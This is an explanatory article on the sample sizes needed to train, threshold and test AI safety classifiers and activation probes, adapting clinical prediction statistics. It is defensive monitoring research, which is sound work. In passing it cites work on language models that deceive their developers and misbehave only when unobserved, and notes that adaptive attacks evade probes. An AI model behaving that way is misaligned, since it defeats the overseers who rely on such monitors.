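# How Many Real Incidents Are Needed to Train a Reliable Safety Classifier

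## Why safety classifiers have few real incidents, and what "reliable" means

A safety classifier is a program that sorts an AI system's traffic into harmful and harmless. Companies that run large language models use them to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, fraud or weapons, and to notice users who may be in danger, for instance of self-harm. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* compares a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons to an email spam filter. The two work in a similar way, but real spam is abundant, while the developer of a safety classifier may have only a few dozen real cases and add examples written by a language model. Whether a few dozen are enough depends on what the developer wants to do with them and how sure of the result they need to be.

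### From score to flag

Most classifiers use a scoring function to give each prompt or conversation a number, which is higher for more suspicious content. They flag everything that scores above a threshold the developer picks. A flag can block the answer, steer the model toward a safer one or send the conversation to a human reviewer.

The scoring function may be a second language model that receives the text. An activation probe needs less compute. It is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal numerical states, which the model already computes as it runs. Google DeepMind uses probes in its Gemini models to detect cyber misuse (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) plots the score of one such probe over 19 consecutive tokens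 (word fragments) of a harmful request. The score starts near zero, climbs as the request unfolds, and triggers a flag at the first token where it exceeds the threshold.

Teams weigh false alarms against missed attacks differently when they set a threshold, so the same scores can produce different classifiers. Alfano and colleagues chose a threshold that flagged at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a validation set. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of errors in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack.

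### Why real incidents are scarce

A real incident is a verified case of the harm the classifier should catch, produced by a real user or attacker. A synthetic record is an example that a language model, or a person working on request, writes for training or testing. Developers rely on synthetic records because real incidents are hard to get, for reasons that vary by type of harm.

Often the harm is rare. The base rate (the share of all traffic that is truly harmful) can be tiny. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a reviewer sampling messages at random would read about 10,000 to find one. A large service still carries many such messages in total, but someone has to find and verify them. For organised misuse, even the total is small. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag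 and colleagues, 2025) states that OpenAI had disrupted and publicly reported just over 40 networks since February 2024. One network may have sent thousands of prompts, but these share operators, aims and habits, so the number of useful examples for training a classifier to catch the next network is probably closer to 40 than to the thousands.

Secrecy and privacy make some real incidents unavailable to developers. When Anthropic built its nuclear classifier with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency had to keep some information classified and the company had to protect its users' data, so they tested the classifier on synthetic prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. On real traffic, it then wrongly flagged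 conversations about news from the Middle East, a kind of harmless conversation that the synthetic prompts evidently didn't represent well.

Real incidents can also be scarce because the harm has rarely or never happened. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, consider language models that deceive their own developers. Verified cases could be scarce because training has made the behaviour disappear, or because a deceptive model misbehaves only rarely or only when it expects nobody to notice. They therefore test what a developer can do with one to three verified cases. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, notes that labelled conversations are lacking for the concepts people most want to monitor, so training data for probes is almost always synthetic.

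Suppose a developer has 40 verified incidents of one kind of misuse and as much harmless traffic as its servers can store. A language model rewrites each incident 20 times, producing 800 synthetic records, called variants. The developer now has 840 positive records, but they all come from the same 40 events. If 30 of the 40 attackers wrote in the same clipped style, most of the variants will have that style too.

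### Three jobs for the same forty incidents

The developer needs real incidents to train the scoring function, set the threshold, and test the finished classifier. The same incident cannot safely serve all three purposes. Training pushes up the scores of the incidents it uses, so a threshold or recall figure computed from those incidents comes out too high.

With enough data, developers can use separate sets for training, setting the threshold and testing. Alfano and colleagues trained on 52,387 conversations, set thresholds on another 6,390 and tested on 6,282 more, though their harmful conversations came largely from automated attacks and outside vendors. Forty incidents are too few to split well. If 20 go to training, 10 to the threshold and 10 to the test, each miss in the test lowers the measured detection rate by ten percentage points. Tyagi and Heimersheim, who trained on as few as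 one positive example, used no validation set in their main experiments and fixed the probes' settings in advance, because with so few positives, none can be spared for validation.

Choosing the threshold is the task that developers most easily forget to reserve data for. They usually pick the threshold that misses, say, 5% of the harmful cases in their sample. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this method on 1,000 datasets, capping the more serious type of error at 5% in each. In about half of them, the true error rate was above 5%. This is expected, because a threshold that misses 5% of the harmful cases in a sample is about as likely to miss more than 5% of all harmful cases as it is to miss fewer.

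Their remedy is to leave some cases out of training, score them, and choose a more cautious threshold from the ranked scores. The most cautious choice available is the lowest score among the n incidents left out. Even that can fail. It misses more than a share α of all harmful cases whenever every one of the n incidents happens to score above the lowest α of the harmful population, and the probability of that is (1 − α)^n. To keep this probability at or below δ, the developer needs

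n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

To be 95% confident that the threshold misses at most 5% of incidents, n must be 59. For at most 10%, n must be 29. The developer with 40 incidents cannot meet the 5% limit even by using all 40 to set the threshold, and meeting the 10% limit leaves only 11 for training and testing together. The calculation also assumes that cases are independent, so variants of the same few incidents do not count separately toward the 29.

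The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, which can become very common when the threshold is low enough to catch nearly everything. Tong and colleagues applied their method to 6,365 historical records that included 60 onsets of state-led mass killing. Their best model could cap missed onsets at about 20%, with 90% confidence, if users accepted false alarms on up to 40% of the other records. Their dataset had 50% more events than the running example.

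### The measures

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags. If it flags 9 of 10 test incidents, its recall is 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. If it flags 50 of 5,000 harmless prompts, that rate is 1%. Lowering the classifier's threshold can raise both rates but never reduce either.

AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless ones score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in 10 of the 12 possible harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Medical researchers call AUC the c-statistic.

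AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of 100 conversations with a predicted probability of 0.2, about 20 should turn out to be harmful. Statisticians often summarize calibration with a slope, which they get by regressing the outcomes on the log odds of the predictions. If a classifier predicts 0.9 and 0.1 where the true frequencies are 0.75 and 0.25, it implies odds of 9 to 1, for or against harm, when the true odds are 3 to 1. The logarithm of 3 is half the logarithm of 9, so the slope is 0.5. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, which is the typical sign of a model built on too little data.

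A classifier overfits when it learns accidental patterns in its training sample that do not recur in new data. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI's moderation classifier could label the bare phrase "all immigrants." as hateful. Of the 21 training examples containing that phrase, 17 were hateful, so the phrase predicted the label much better in that sample than it does elsewhere.

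Optimism measures overfitting as the difference between a model's score on the data it was built from and its score on new data from the same population. A probe with an AUC of 0.97 on its own training records and 0.85 on fresh incidents has an optimism of 0.12. Optimism doesn't include accuracy lost because the population changed. *Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2024), a guide for medical researchers, separates reproducibility, which is accuracy on new patients from the same population, from transportability, which is accuracy on patients from a different but related one. A classifier trained on 40 incidents can lose accuracy because it overfitted them, and lose more because next year's attackers behave differently.

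### What a low base rate does to the flags

Recall and the false-positive rate can both look excellent while most flags are wrong. Take one million prompts of which 400 are harmful, which is about the rate that Markov and colleagues found for self-harm. A classifier with 90% recall flags 360 of the 400. With a false-positive rate of 1% it also flags 9,996 of the 999,600 harmless prompts. Of its 10,356 flags, 360 are right, or about 3.5%. This share is the classifier's precision, and for any base rate π it is

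precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate).

For half the flags to be right at this base rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.036%, or one false alarm in roughly 2,800 harmless prompts. Raising recall barely helps, since even at 100% recall the original classifier's precision would only reach 3.8%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) does a similar calculation for defences against AI-assisted fraud. With 90% of attacks stopped and a base rate of 0.1%, cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% raises precision from 8.3% to 47.4%.

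Published test results tend to hide this. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) examines eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents that an attacker has taken over. In test sets that mixed attacks or anomalies with normal cases, 16% to 86% of the cases were attacks or anomalies. One of the paper's detectors had an AUC of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2% it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The kind of harmless traffic also matters. Changing only the share of harmless sessions that resemble attacks moved the detector's precision between 3.9% and 11.7%. At a fixed threshold, Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 5.44% of the harmless conversations in a deliberately difficult test set, but 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from elsewhere.

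A developer with a million harmless prompts can measure a false-positive rate of 0.036% quite precisely, provided the prompts resemble live traffic and few of them are harmful ones that went undetected. Recall is harder to measure because every test case has to be a real incident. A classifier may have 90% recall, but the developer can't confirm it without enough incidents to test on. A classifier should therefore count as reliable only if the developer knows its recall to within a stated margin, measured on incidents that weren't used to build it, at a false-positive rate the service can tolerate.

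### The medical precedent

Medical researchers have worked on a closely related problem for decades. A clinical prediction model takes facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and test results, and returns the probability of an outcome, often a yes-or-no event such as death within 30 days of an operation. The outcome is frequently uncommon, and researchers have only the cases their hospital or registry has recorded. Efthimiou and colleagues cite reviews that counted 606 models related to covid-19 and 363 for cardiovascular disease. Many clinical prediction models are poor. A review of 308 models in psychiatry judged most of them to be at high risk of bias, and researchers across the field often try to estimate many parameters from few data points. These failures led statisticians to work out how many events a model needs and how to measure overfitting when there are too few, which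 is part of why the field is useful here.

Safety classifiers resemble clinical models most closely in having few events and many features, and in both fields it is tempting to report the score on the training data. If anything, the problem is more extreme for safety classifiers. The probe of Alfano and colleagues has about 350,000 trainable parameters, whereas a clinical model may have ten or twenty.

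The analogy with clinical risk scores is looser in other respects. Attackers, unlike patients, try to evade detection by rewriting their prompts, and Kramár and colleagues concede that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. A good clinical study also follows everyone enrolled, so researchers learn of the deaths their model failed to predict. Misuse that nobody notices never becomes a verified incident, so the developer's 40 incidents include only those that somebody caught, which may be the clumsier ones.

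Another difference from medicine is that a probe's features come from a language model that has already learned a great deal from other text, so the probe doesn't have to learn what an attack is from 40 examples. A simple count of parameters therefore probably overestimates how many examples it needs. Researchers who work with medical images often start from pretrained networks too, but most of medicine's theory about sample size was developed for models trained from scratch.

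Finally, a developer can use a language model to turn 40 real incidents into 840 examples in an afternoon by rewriting them. Hospitals cannot multiply recorded deaths this way, and the standard medical formulas, which are based on the number of events, do not distinguish rewritten events from original ones. The closest medical equivalent is a patient measured 21 times, whom statisticians do not count as 21 people.

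## Theory: how many incidents training needs

Since the 1990s, medical researchers have used a rule of thumb that fitting a model requires at least 10 outcome events for each candidate parameter. Candidate parameters include every coefficient the developer considered fitting, even those later dropped. By this rule, 40 real incidents are enough to fit a classifier with four candidate parameters. The rule counts events rather than patients because the number of events limits the information in the data when events are rare. Activation probes often have thousands of parameters, so by this rule almost nobody has enough incidents to train one.

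### Why ten events per parameter is a poor rule

The rule comes from a few simulation studies of whether a model's coefficients came out biased or imprecise. *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2019) lists later recommendations of 15, 20 and even 50 events per parameter. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) cites work that found 5 adequate when the predictors are weakly correlated and the fitting method penalises large coefficients.

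One reason for the disagreement is that the right number depends on how well the features predict the outcome. In a small sample, a strong signal is easier to distinguish from chance patterns than a weak one. Riley and colleagues therefore replaced the rule with a calculation that takes the expected strength of the signal as an input. It applies to logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. The simplest activation probes are also logistic regressions, so the calculation is at least designed for their type of model.

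### From overfitting to a sample size

The calculation starts from the shrinkage factor S, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the fitted coefficients to correct for overfitting. One of the paper's examples is a model of one-year mortality among diabetes patients starting dialysis, built on 394 patients, 84 of whom died. Its developers estimated S at 0.903 and multiplied every coefficient by it, which reduced the coefficient for smoking from 0.631 to 0.570.

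That estimate came from resampling data the developers already had. To plan ahead, Riley and colleagues use an approximation by the statisticians Van Houwelingen and Le Cessie:

S = 1 − p / LR.

Here p is the number of candidate parameters. LR, the likelihood ratio statistic, measures how much better the model fits its training data than a model with no features, which gives every record the same probability. For each model, we add up the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the records' true labels, and LR is twice the difference between the two sums. A feature unrelated to the outcome still raises LR by about 1 on average, because fitting always picks up some chance patterns in the data. So p parameters raise LR by about p through chance alone, and S is the share of LR that remains after subtracting p. For S to reach 0.9, LR has to be at least ten times p.

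Nobody knows LR before collecting the data. But LR grows in proportion to the number of records n, and the Cox-Snell R² expresses it per record:

R² = 1 − exp(−LR / n), or equivalently LR = −n ln(1 − R²).

This R² is a counterpart, for yes-or-no outcomes, of the share of variance that a linear regression explains. On the training data it comes out too high because of overfitting, and its value on new data is roughly S times as large. Writing R² for the value on new data, the training value is R²/S. Putting that into the formula for S and solving for n gives

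n = p / ((S − 1) ln(1 − R²/S)).

With 20 parameters, an expected R² of 0.1 and a target of S = 0.9, n is 20 / (0.1 × 0.1178), or 1,698 people. If 10% of them have the outcome, that is 170 events, or 8.5 per parameter. If 30% do, it is 509 events, or 25.5 per parameter. The old rule gives 200 events in both cases.

The two cases differ so much because the same R² represents a different level of performance in each. Cox-Snell R² cannot reach 1 for a yes-or-no outcome, and its maximum falls as events become rarer, from 0.75 when half the records are events to 0.33 at 5% and 0.11 at 1%. An R² of 0.1 is therefore close to perfect when 1% of records are events and poor when half are. Nagelkerke's R² divides Cox-Snell R² by its maximum, so it always runs from 0 to 1 and is easier to interpret.

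### Two further criteria

A shrinkage factor of 0.9 limits overfitting in relative terms. Riley and colleagues add a limit in absolute terms, which is that Nagelkerke's R² on the training data should exceed its value on new data by at most 0.05. This holds if

S ≥ R²ₙ / (R²ₙ + 0.05),

where R²ₙ is the expected Nagelkerke value. For a model with R²ₙ above 0.45 the required S is higher than 0.9, and the developer has to put the higher value into the formula for n.

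The last criterion requires enough data to estimate the overall share of events, φ, to within five percentage points. That takes n = (1.96 / 0.05)² φ(1 − φ) records, for instance 385 when half the records are events and 139 when 10% are. The minimum sample size is the largest of the three numbers.

Two medical examples show how much the required sample size can vary. The first is a model to diagnose Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, with 24 parameters, a prevalence of 17.4% and an R² of 0.288 (48% of its maximum). The three criteria give sample sizes of 623, 668 and 221 people, so the model needs 668, including about 116 with the disease, or 4.8 per parameter. The second is a model to predict whether a blood clot will recur, with 25 parameters and an R² of only 0.051. The shrinkage criterion alone gives 4,286 people and 577 recurrences, or 23 per parameter. Ten per parameter would be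 about twice what the first model needs but less than half what the second needs, and would give the second an expected shrinkage factor of 0.79.

The p in these formulas has to count everything the developer tried. A team that screens 200 features and keeps the best 10 has 200 candidate parameters, because any of the 200 could have looked predictive by chance in that sample. A team that trains a probe on each layer of a language model and keeps the best one also has to increase p, although it is less clear by how much.

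### A classifier with ten parameters

Suppose a developer trains a classifier with 10 parameters on records of which 10% are real incidents. The maximum Cox-Snell R² at that share is 0.478. If the classifier achieves a Nagelkerke R² of 0.5, its Cox-Snell R² is 0.239, and reaching S = 0.9 requires 324 records. The second criterion raises the target for S to 0.909, which requires 361 records, including 36 incidents. If the Nagelkerke R² is only 0.15, the Cox-Snell R² is 0.0717, and the developer needs 1,205 records, including 120 incidents.

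Riley and colleagues suggest these two values of R² as defaults when no earlier model exists. The lower value is for ordinary medical prediction, where the predictors explain little of the outcome. The higher value is for cases where a predictor measures the process that leads to the outcome, as when organ function is used to predict death in intensive care within 48 hours. A misuse classifier resembles the second case because its input is the request it has to classify. The first case may be closer if the attacker has disguised the harm, or if the harm only becomes visible across many innocent-looking requests.

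A still better signal would not reduce the required sample much. At a Nagelkerke R² of 0.9, the second criterion alone determines the sample size, which falls only to 314 records with 31 incidents. At this share of positives, the method requires at least about three events per parameter.

The formula can also run backward, to give the overfitting to expect from a fixed number of incidents. With 40 incidents and 360 harmless records, the expected shrinkage factors are these:

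| Candidate parameters | S if Nagelkerke R² is 0.5 | S if Nagelkerke R² is 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.39 |

The developer in the running example can therefore use 11 parameters if the signal is strong and 3 if it is weak. Someone who entered all 840 positive records as events would wrongly conclude that the model could use about 230.

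An activation probe that reads a state of 4,096 numbers, a common width, has at least 4,096 coefficients. If 10% of the examples are positive, the formula gives roughly 14,800 incidents for the strong signal and 49,300 for the weak one. The probe of Alfano and colleagues has 350,000 parameters, so it would need about 1.3 million incidents for the strong signal, but their whole training set held 52,387 conversations. Either such probes overfit badly, or the raw parameter count is the wrong input to the formula.

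### When positives are rare

Harmless traffic is plentiful, so a developer can make positives a much smaller share of the training set. With 10 parameters, a Nagelkerke R² of 0.5 and 1 positive in 1,000, the same calculation gives 12,692 records but only 13 incidents, compared with 36 incidents at 10% positives. It seems that adding harmless records could replace about two thirds of the real incidents.

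Most of that saving comes from holding Nagelkerke R² constant instead of AUC. Nobody knows a classifier's Nagelkerke R² in advance, but developers often have an AUC from a similar classifier, and AUC doesn't depend on the share of positives. Riley, Van Calster and Collins, in *A note on estimating the Cox-Snell R2 from a reported C statistic*, show how to estimate R² from an AUC. They assume that the scores of positives and negatives follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves is then √2 times the inverse normal of the AUC, and a simulation of a million records gives R². In 100 simulated models that broke the bell-curve assumption to varying degrees, the estimated R² mostly stayed close to the true one. Pasquier (2026), in *Analytical computation of the Cox–Snell R2CS from a reported C statistic*, replaces the simulation with two integrals that a computer solves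 almost instantly.

For a classifier with 10 parameters and an AUC of 0.90, the conversion and the first two criteria together give:

| Share of positives in training | Nagelkerke R² | Records | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.59 | 196 | 98 |
| 10% | 0.45 | 366 | 37 |
| 0.1% | 0.21 | about 27,600 | 28 |

At equal AUC, training needs 9 fewer incidents when positives make up 0.1% of the data instead of 10%, but about 27,000 more harmless records. The number of incidents needed would drop to 13 only if the classifier had an AUC of about 0.98, which corresponds to a Nagelkerke R² of 0.5 at 0.1% positives. At 10% positives, an AUC of about 0.92 gives the same R².

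Nagelkerke's R² falls as incidents become rarer because rare events are harder to predict, even at the same AUC. With 10% positives, a model without features loses about 3.3 units of log-likelihood per incident, and a classifier with an AUC of 0.90 recovers 1.2 of them. With 1 positive in 1,000, the loss is 7.9 units per incident, and the classifier recovers 1.6. It recovers slightly more per incident, which is why training needs fewer incidents, but a much smaller share of the total. In an extreme case from medicine, cited in Riley and colleagues' 2019 paper, a model for predicting blood clots after childbirth, which follow 7.2 in 10,000 deliveries, had a Cox-Snell R² of 0.001 but an AUC of 0.70.

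The first row of the table matters more in practice than the last. Developers often balance their training sets, with one harmless example for each harmful one. By this calculation, balancing is wasteful, because a balanced set needs 98 incidents to do what 37 can do with nine times as many harmless records. Harmless records are easy to collect, so there is little reason to discard them.

The table leaves out the criterion on the overall share of events because a developer who assembles a training set decides that share. The criterion is also very easy to meet for rare harms. Ensor's *Sample Size for Development of a Prediction Model* (2023), the manual for the software that implements the method, sets the margin of error at plus or minus 0.05 for every outcome. When the true share is 0.001, two records are enough to meet it. A developer would need about 96,000 randomly sampled records, containing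 96 incidents, to estimate a base rate of 1 in 1,000 to within a fifth of its value.

### Features enough to separate anything

With 4,096 features and a few hundred records, the formula has a more basic problem than the size of its answer, because logistic regression has no finite fit from which to calculate the LR. Logistic regression chooses the coefficients that give the training labels the highest probability. If some combination of features puts every incident on one side of a line and every harmless record on the other, doubling all the coefficients raises the probability of labels the model already gets right. Doubling them again raises it further, so no finite set of coefficients is best.

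Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, worked out when a finite estimate exists. They assume normally distributed features and let the number of features p and the number of records n grow in a fixed proportion. A finite estimate almost always exists when p/n is below a threshold and almost never exists when it is above. If the features are unrelated to the labels, the threshold is 0.5 when the labels split evenly and 0.255 when 90% of them fall on one side. In simulated datasets of 4,000 records with the 90% split, a finite estimate always existed below a ratio of 0.24 and never existed above 0.28. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to a wider family of feature distributions.

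In a training set with 10% positives, the limit of 0.255 features per record is about 2.6 features per incident, so the developer with 40 incidents and 360 harmless records reaches it at about 102 features. Beyond that, even pure noise features will usually separate the incidents from the harmless records, and features that carry real signal will do so with fewer features. Adding harmless records raises the limit only slowly. At 1 positive in 1,000, Candès and Sur's formula gives a limit of 8.4 features per incident, or about 340 features for 40 incidents among 40,000 records. A probe with 4,096 features is far above both limits.

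A perfect score on the training data is therefore no evidence that such a probe has learned anything. It isn't evidence of failure either, since a line that separates the training data may also separate new data.

Estimates also become unreliable well before the limit. In *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, Sur and Candès (2018) simulated 4,000 records with 800 features, or five records per feature. The fitted coefficients were about 1.5 times too large, so the model predicted near certainty where the true probability was moderate. For features with no effect, the coefficients varied from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 4.75, compared with 2.66 under the classical formula.

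Sur and Candès conclude that the rule of 10 events per parameter is "not at all valid" when there are many features, but their simulation doesn't quite test the rule. About half of their 4,000 records were positive, which makes 2.5 events per parameter, so someone following the rule would not have fitted the model. The simulation is better evidence against the looser habit, which they also criticise, of trusting the standard formulas once there are five records per feature.

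### Effective parameters

Developers avoid infinite coefficients by penalising large ones. A ridge penalty adds (λ/2) times the sum of the squared coefficients to the quantity that training minimises, where λ is a number the developer chooses. Any λ above zero keeps the coefficients finite, whatever the number of features. The penalty also limits how closely the model can fit its training data, and statisticians measure the remaining flexibility as the effective number of parameters.

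To compute it, one rotates the features into independent directions and finds how much information the data hold about the coefficient along each one. Call this vⱼ for direction j. (In technical terms, the vⱼ are the eigenvalues of the information matrix.) The effective number of parameters is

Σⱼ vⱼ / (vⱼ + λ).

A direction counts as nearly one full parameter if the data provide much more information about it than the penalty λ, and as nearly zero if they provide much less. With 400 records, the data can provide information about at most 400 directions, so a probe with 4,096 coefficients has at most 400 effective parameters, even when the penalty is very weak.

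Suppose that 5 directions have v = 900, another 20 have v = 100, the next 375 have v = 1, and the rest have v = 0. With a penalty of λ = 100, the first 5 directions count as 0.9 effective parameters each, the next 20 as 0.5 each, and the 375 together as 3.7, for a total of 18.2. With λ = 900, the total is 4.9. If we use these totals as p in the formula of Riley and colleagues, with 10% positives and a Nagelkerke R² of 0.5, we need 66 incidents at λ = 100 and 18 at λ = 900. Forty incidents would then be enough at some penalty between the two, even though the probe always has 4,096 coefficients.

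This substitution is only a rough guide, because the approximation S = 1 − p/LR is for models fitted without a penalty and need not hold exactly for others. The effective parameter count also doesn't show that a penalty shrinks real effects along with accidental ones. A heavy penalty does little damage if the difference between harmful and harmless requests lies along one of the 5 strong directions, but if it lies along one of the 375 weak ones, the penalty removes most of it and the classifier fails even though it has very few effective parameters.

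The number of incidents a probe needs depends largely on whether the underlying language model has a strong direction that separates attacks from ordinary requests. Statistical theory can't determine whether such a direction exists, but probes that succeed with a handful of positive examples, such as those of Tyagi and Heimersheim, suggest that it sometimes does.

### Correcting for an enriched training set

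A classifier trained on 10% positives will give probabilities that are far too high on live traffic, where the share of positives may be 1 in 1,000. The developer can correct this without retraining, because in a logistic regression the share of positives affects only the intercept, the constant that the model adds to every score. In Pasquier's equations for the two bell curves, the coefficient on the score equals the distance between the curves, and the share of positives φ appears only in the intercept, as log(φ / (1 − φ)).

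The political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng described the resulting correction in 2001, in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*. If ȳ is the share of positives in the training set and τ the base rate in the real population, then

corrected intercept = fitted intercept − ln[ ((1 − τ) / τ) × (ȳ / (1 − ȳ)) ].

With ȳ = 0.1 and τ = 0.001, the term in square brackets is 999 × (1/9) = 111, and its logarithm is 4.71. Subtracting 4.71 from the intercept divides the odds of every prediction by 111. If the uncorrected model gave a conversation a 90% probability of harm (odds of 9 to 1), the corrected probability is 7.5% (odds of 0.081 to 1). A probability of 50% drops to 0.9%.

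The correction moves every score by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking of conversations or the AUC. A team that sets its threshold by a tolerable false-positive rate on live traffic will flag the same conversations with or without it. The correction matters when a team uses the probabilities themselves, for example to send every conversation with a probability above 5% to a human reviewer.

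Correcting the intercept also requires knowing the base rate. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the conversation scored at 90% should drop to 0.8%, about a ninth of the earlier figure. The correction fixes only the effect of mixing positives and negatives in the wrong proportion. It assumes that the incidents are typical of all harmful traffic and the harmless records of all harmless traffic. If the 40 incidents are the clumsy ones that somebody happened to catch, the coefficients are wrong too, and changing the intercept won't fix them.

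### Simulating the whole procedure

The 2019 formula covers unpenalised regression, which few safety classifiers use. It also gives an average result, but a developer with one set of 40 incidents will train one classifier, which may do worse than average. *A general sample size framework* (Riley, Whittle and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems by simulating the whole development process, a method that in principle works for any learning algorithm.

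The developer first specifies the features, their distribution, and a reference model, which is an equation that stands in for the truth. From these, a computer generates a large target population, typically of at least 100,000 records, in which the true risk of each record is known. The computer then draws a training set of the planned size and fits a classifier by exactly the planned method, including any selection of features and tuning of penalties. It measures how the classifier performs on the target population and how far the classifier falls short of the reference model. The paper recommends at least 1,000 repetitions, each with a new training set. The results show the average performance and how much it varies. If it varies too much, the developer tries a larger training set.

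This allows a stricter target than the acceptable average used in the old formulas. An assurance target requires a high probability, such as 80% or 90%, that the one classifier a developer actually trains will be acceptable.

The paper's example is a model of complications in pregnant women with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. It has 10 parameters, a reference AUC of 0.76, and an outcome that occurs in 68% of patients. The older criterion for overfitting gives a sample size of 456 women. With that sample, unpenalised regression had an average calibration slope of 0.89 in the target population, almost exactly the criterion's target of 0.9. But only 36% of the 1,000 simulated models had a slope between 0.9 and 1.1, and only 57% had one between 0.85 and 1.15. A form of ridge regression that also accounts for uncertainty about the right penalty raised the share in the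 wider range to 70%, but reaching 90% took about 1,000 women, roughly double the original sample.

The simulations with 75 women, of whom about 51 had complications, are closer to the situation of a developer with 40 incidents. Unpenalised regression had an average slope of 0.45, so its predictions were far too extreme. Adding 10 features of pure noise cut the slope to 0.17. Ordinary ridge regression made predictions that were too moderate on average, with a mean slope of 1.83, but the slope ranged from 0.18 to 8.14 in 95% of the simulations. The ridge penalty is meant to protect the model from the effects of a small sample, but it has to be tuned on that same sample, and here the choice was close to arbitrary.

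The ranking held up better than the probabilities. With 75 women, the average AUC was 0.68 for the unpenalised model and 0.70 for the ridge method, out of a possible 0.76. Both fell short, but by much less than the slopes suggest. A safety classifier that only has to rank conversations, with a threshold set on other data, therefore probably needs fewer incidents than one whose probabilities have to be right. The 2019 formula is for classifiers that need accurate probabilities, so it overestimates the number of incidents needed for ranking alone.

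More flexible algorithms did not need less data. With 456 women, a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, had an AUC of 0.69 with deep trees and 0.72 with shallow ones. Regression without a penalty reached 0.75, though the comparison favours regression somewhat because the reference model was a regression. Shamsutdinova and colleagues compared sample size methods on three medical datasets and found that machine learning models needed 5 to 10 times as much data as regression on average.

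A developer of a safety classifier could run the same procedure using a large labelled set from a related kind of misuse as the target population. Each repetition would draw 40 incidents and some thousands of harmless records, train the probe, and check whether it reached, say, 80% recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The developer could also add 20 variants of each incident and measure how much they help. The main weakness is the stand-in population. If a language model wrote it, its attacks are probably more alike than those of real attackers, and the simulation will overstate how adequate 40 incidents are.

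Even for ordinary medical data, the assumptions behind a simulation can change the required sample size severalfold. In one case, with 10 predictors, an AUC of 0.82 and an outcome in 6.3% of patients, Shamsutdinova and colleagues used two simulation programs to estimate the sample size at which logistic regression would reach a calibration slope of 0.9 with high probability. One program gave 940 patients (about 59 events) and the other gave 3,510 (about 221 events).

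## Theory: how many incidents testing needs

The number of incidents needed for testing is easier to work out than the number needed for training, because it doesn't depend on the features or the algorithm. A classifier either catches a test incident or misses it, so its measured recall is a proportion, like the share of heads in a series of coin tosses. The margin of error depends on the recall and on the number of independent incidents in the test, so adding harmless records doesn't reduce it.

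### The margin of error on recall

Suppose the developer in the running example has trained a classifier on other data and can use all 40 incidents to test it. The classifier catches 38, a recall of 95%. The exact 95% confidence interval for its true recall is 83.1% to 99.4%. If the true recall were 83.1%, the classifier would catch 38 or more of 40 incidents only 2.5% of the time. If it were 99.4%, the classifier would catch 38 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The classifier may therefore miss as many as one attack in 6 or as few as one in 160.

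Many evaluations of language models use a simpler formula based on the bell curve, r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the measured recall and n the number of incidents. Here it gives 88.2% to 101.8%. If the classifier had caught all 40 incidents, the interval would have zero width, wrongly implying that recall is certain to be perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated evaluations with between 3 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, a better approximation, because the exact interval tends to be wider than necessary. For 38 out of 40, the Wilson interval is 83.5% to 98.6%, so the choice between the two makes little difference here.

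Testing on the variants as well would be a more serious mistake. If the classifier catches 38 of the 40 incidents with all their variants and misses the other two with all of theirs, it catches 798 of 840 records. Recall is still 95%, but the Wilson interval narrows to between 93% and 96% even though the variants add no information. Some formulas adjust for clustered records, but Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard one also gives wrong intervals when the sample is small.

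To plan a test, the developer can choose an acceptable width w for the interval and solve for the number of incidents. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, do this for medical models and suggest a width of at most ten percentage points. Their formula amounts to

n = r(1 − r) × (3.92 / w)².

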